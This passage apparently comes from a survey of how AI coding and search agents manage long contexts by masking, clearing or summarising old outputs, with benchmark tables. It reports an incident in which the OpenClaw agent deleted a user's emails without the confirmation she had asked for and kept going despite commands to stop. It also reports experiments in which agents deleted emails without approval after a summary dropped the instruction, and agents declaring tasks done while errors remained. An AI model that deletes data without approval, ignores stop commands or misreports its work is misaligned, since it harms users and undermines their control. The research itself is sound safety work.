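Masking doesn't stop the context from growing, because reasoning and tool calls still accumulate. The researchers therefore tried masking from the start and summarising only after many more turns. On 50 tasks with Qwen3-Coder, this cost 7 percent less than masking alone and 11 percent less than summaries alone. The settings need tuning, however. In a second harness, OpenHands, success dropped sharply when the agent kept only its ten latest outputs, and masking matched summaries only after the researchers raised the number to 58. They think OpenHands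 needs the higher number because it leaves failed attempts in the history, so ten outputs cover less useful work.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on much longer tasks, such as reproducing the results of a machine-learning paper. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness compacted the context at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, scored 0.38 out of 1 on the paper-reproduction tasks with the lowest limit and about 0.60 with limits of 260,000 or more.

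Clearing old outputs in addition to summarising made little difference on these tasks. Deleting the agent's earlier reasoning before the summary lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 but did not lower the other two models' scores. GPT-5.4's reasoning seems to have held information that the summary needed. But the paper tasks covered only three papers, with two runs for each model and setting, so small effects could easily have gone unnoticed.

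### Larger gains for search agents

Search agents read long web pages, many of them irrelevant, and masking has helped them more. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) masked all but the five latest outputs and let the agent reopen any earlier page. Masking raised accuracy in 16 of the 17 combinations of model and search tool they tested on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions. The table shows results for five models with the best search tool.

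| Model | Nothing removed | Masking | Extra tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 48.1% | 58.9% | 32.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 62.9% | 74.6% | 53.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 79.4% | 79.5% | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.5% | 84.3% | 57.7 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 80.7% | 79.6% | 48.3 |

The researchers attribute the pattern to differences in how well models already ignore irrelevant text. Masking helps most when the search tool finds the evidence but the model cannot separate it from the irrelevant text. A stronger model has less to gain, and masking may remove evidence it would have used. DeepSeek doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because it gained 3.8 points despite a high starting score.

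Agents with masking made 20 to 92 more tool calls per question across all 17 combinations, so some of the gain may come from searching longer rather than from having less irrelevant text in the context. Zhang and colleagues describe masking as a trade of tokens for turns. On the GAIA question set, gpt-oss-120b made no more calls with masking than without it, and its accuracy fell from 72.8 to 68.0 percent. These scores are consistent with a set of 103 questions, in which case the drop is five questions.

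### Recall tools that agents rarely use

Fan and colleagues separated the harm of old text from the harm of running out of space. They gave four models context windows of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens and compared five strategies: no management, clearing, clearing with recall, summarising, and a staged combination of all three. Without management, a run ended as soon as it outgrew its window. The table gives success rates on SWE-bench Verified, averaged from the four models' scores.

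| | 32K | 64K | 96K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No management | 10.0% | 34.3% | 45.2% | 48.1% |
| Average of the four strategies | 45.6% | 50.2% | 50.7% | 50.8% |

The large gain at 32,000 tokens came mostly from preventing context overflow. Without management, 78.7 percent of runs overflowed the smallest window and 8.7 percent overflowed the largest, while no managed run overflowed. At 128,000 tokens, the average advantage was only 2.7 points.

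The second row is more informative about old outputs. Agents with a 128,000-token window could keep twice as much history as those with 64,000, yet they solved almost the same share of tasks. On these repairs, the extra old text was therefore mostly useless rather than harmful. The harness cut every output at 24,000 characters, so the experiment did not test how agents cope with very long ones.

Giving agents a tool to recall cleared outputs made almost no difference. Across 32 comparisons, clearing with recall beat plain clearing 15 times, lost 14 times and tied three times, scoring 0.36 points lower on average. In 36 of the 64 settings that offered the recall tool, no agent used it. Average use fell from 0.54 calls per task with the smallest window to 0.007 with the largest. The smallest model, Nemotron-3 30B, used the tool most, averaging 4.3 recalls per command-line task in one setting,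 but still did worse than with plain clearing.

One likely reason is that a coding agent can reopen a file or rerun a command, which also gives it the current version instead of an old copy. Salle and colleagues saw no benefit from a similar safeguard, in which the harness saved the full history to a file before each summary. GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.24 on the paper tasks with the saved copy and 0.38 without it.

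The staged strategy had the lowest average cost at every window size. It cleared bulky outputs when the context reached 60 percent of the usable window and summarised only if the history was still above 85 percent. Clearing early meant the harness needed fewer summaries.

### What completion scores hide

An agent that has lost information may fetch it again and still finish the task. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (Liu, 2026) measured this extra work in a simulated project with ten tasks and a limit of 24 turns. The agent had three tools for looking up information, such as a task's dependencies or whether a resource was free, and a fourth for executing a task.

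The project came in two versions. In the first, the environment revealed some constraints only when the agent tried to execute a task, for example that the task would fail a certain number of times before it succeeded. The agent could not look these constraints up again, so they existed only in its history. In the second, the agent could rederive everything it needed from the public list of tasks and dependencies.

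Liu's harness kept the most recent turns and deleted the rest, including the reasoning. The table shows averages for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the first version.

| History kept | Tasks completed | Lookups | Executions | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 83% | 22.2 | 17.3 | 22.9 |
| Two fifths | 81% | 33.3 | 16.4 | 22.8 |
| One fifth | 72% | 55.1 | 16.3 | 23.1 |
| One tenth | 66% | 63.2 | 13.9 | 23.6 |

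When models kept a fifth of their history, they made more than twice as many lookups, but the fall in completion was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Completion fell significantly only when they kept a tenth. The difference was clearest for GPT-5.5. With a fifth of its history, its lookups rose from 21.0 to 63.9, but its completion rate also rose, from 80 to 85 percent.

In the second version of the project, DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 completed every task with either the full history or a fifth of it, but each made about 22 more lookups with the shorter history. Liu tested three models on both versions and found that lookups rose with the shorter history in all six comparisons, significantly in five, while task completion did not change significantly in any.

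Liu treats the result of a run as three numbers:

> outcome = (tasks completed, lookups, executions)

A completion score measures only whether the agent finishes the task, so two methods can look equal even if one makes the agent do far more work. In this experiment, the turn limit also helped to hide the extra work. An agent could make several calls in one turn, and DeepSeek went from about 1.7 calls per turn with the full history to 3.1 with a fifth of it. The repeated lookups therefore used few extra turns, although in a real service each one could take time and cost money. If the limit had been on calls instead of turns, more tasks would probably have gone unfinished.

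Liu put parts of the missing history back to find out which information caused the repeated lookups. In this batch, DeepSeek with a fifth of its history completed 66 percent of the tasks and made 72.9 tool calls. Restoring the information it could have looked up raised completion to 80 percent and cut the calls to 35.8. Restoring the constraints that existed only in the history raised completion to 78 percent but only reduced the calls to 69.0.

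The choice of what to keep made a large difference at the same length. When the harness replaced the deleted turns with a list of facts the agent had observed, DeepSeek completed 83 percent of the tasks with 39.0 calls, about the same as with the full history. In another test, lookups rose by 57 percent when the facts the agent could look up again were replaced with invented ones about nonexistent tasks and resources, but completion did not change significantly.

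Removing old outputs does not always lead to more repeated lookups. Deleting old turns caused no increase in ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent can generally see the relevant objects again by looking. The agent completed only about a tenth of those tasks with or without deletion, so this test is little evidence of how deletion affects completion. In Lindenbauer and colleagues' coding tasks, masking made Gemini's runs slightly shorter, perhaps because it leaves the agent's reasoning in place while Liu's method deletes it.

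### Instructions lost in a summary

If an instruction exists only in the conversation, an agent that loses it can't look it up again. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described an apparent case, which Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Yue had connected the agent OpenClaw to an email inbox and told it to ask for confirmation before acting. The set-up had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on the real one the agent began deleting emails without asking, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

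Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's explanation that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction: "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction." If so, bulky tool outputs pushed a user's instruction out of the context. But this is Yue's own explanation, and Yue was unsure whether leftover instructions to "be proactive" had also contributed. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* reports that the agent also carried on despite repeated commands to stop, which the loss of an earlier instruction does not explain. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the database describes an attempt to delete emails.

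Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, modelled an experiment on this incident. They asked gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. When the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, the harness replaced it with a summary. The agent then received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletions.

The agent deleted nothing in the 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without approval in 30 of them afterwards. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37 percent). It also did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction (8 percent). The sessions combine 20 random starting points with five wordings of the message telling the agent to continue, so they are not 100 independent tests.

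Restating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The summary may have changed the task as well as omitting a rule. In the session that Wang and colleagues publish, the user had asked only for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails.

In a larger set of tests, the researchers inserted similar instructions into long conversations and research logs. Summaries and other compaction methods kept only 17 percent of these instructions on average. Many of the contexts were unrelated conversations joined together, which may have made an inserted instruction seem unimportant. But even when constraints occurred naturally in logs of coding agents, the methods kept at most 28.6 percent of them. Summaries of shorter contexts did better, keeping about 90 percent of the instructions in one set of 10,000-token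 logs. Extracting the instructions separately and attaching them to the summary kept more than 90 percent even in long contexts.

Salle and colleagues found the same problem in tasks where an agent must rebuild an existing program from scratch. The user's request contains three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

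The scores on these tasks barely changed, because the agent's files on disk still showed what it had built and what it still had to do. But nothing on disk recorded the rules. Lindenbauer and colleagues' comparison could not have revealed this problem either, because both of their methods always kept the user's original request.

A harness can avoid this loss by clearing only tool outputs, or by copying the user's messages into the new context word for word. Neither method protects a latent requirement if the harness removes the only clue to it, such as a backup flag in a file listing, before the agent has written the requirement down.

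### When a clean history hides a real error

Old tool outputs also record the agent's mistakes. Leaving these mistakes out of a summary saves space and may avoid misleading the agent, but they can still have effects after the history is cleaned. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*.

The experiment used 319 runs of AgentCE-Bench's grid tasks in which an agent had entered a wrong value. It restored each run to the same point, changed only the history, and let GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue for up to 24 steps. The table shows how many of the next few unfinished or wrong cells held the correct value at the end.

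| History | Correct cells |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| With a neutral note | 50.6% |
| With a truthful note about the mistake and the correct value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The last two histories both contain the correct value, so an agent that copied what it saw would have done well with either. The truthful note raised the score by 15.2 points over the neutral one. The rewritten history lowered it by 6.4 points compared with no edit, although the grid was the same in every case. The agent may have treated the cell as finished, but that does not explain the whole loss, because most of it occurred in other cells.

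A second experiment used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, and stopped each run just after the agent had changed a database. This experiment varied the database as well as the history: the history showed either success or failure, and the database either contained the change or did not. The table gives the share of whole tasks completed.

| Message in the history | Change missing from the database | Change present |
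|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.5% | 48.9% |
| Failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

A success message lowered completion by 16.9 points when the change was missing and raised it by 10.4 points when the change was present. Cleaning therefore harms the agent when the new history describes a problem as solved but the problem still exists, and can help when the harness or the agent has corrected the error.

Agents repeated the request in 53 percent of runs after a false success message, compared with 10 percent after a true one, so they did not rely on the message alone. The failure message also stated that no data had changed, so the two messages differed in detail as well as in truth.

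Pakhomov and colleagues wrote these edits themselves and did not test a real compaction system, so their results do not measure how often summaries cause this harm. The truthful note is also an unrealistic remedy, because a harness seldom knows the correct value. Still, undetected errors were common on AgentCE-Bench. In 393 of the 1,074 original runs where the agent declared the task finished, the grid contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as entered. An agent that summarised its own work at that point would probably have listed the wrong cell as done. On AppWorld, all 72 successful database changes that the researchers checked had taken effect, so the researchers had to create the mismatch themselves.

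Clearing is less risky than rewriting in this respect, because a stub contains no statement that a call succeeded. But if the cleared output was an error message, the history still contains the call but not the evidence that it failed. Zhang and colleagues' masking method for search agents avoids this by keeping every error message, however old.
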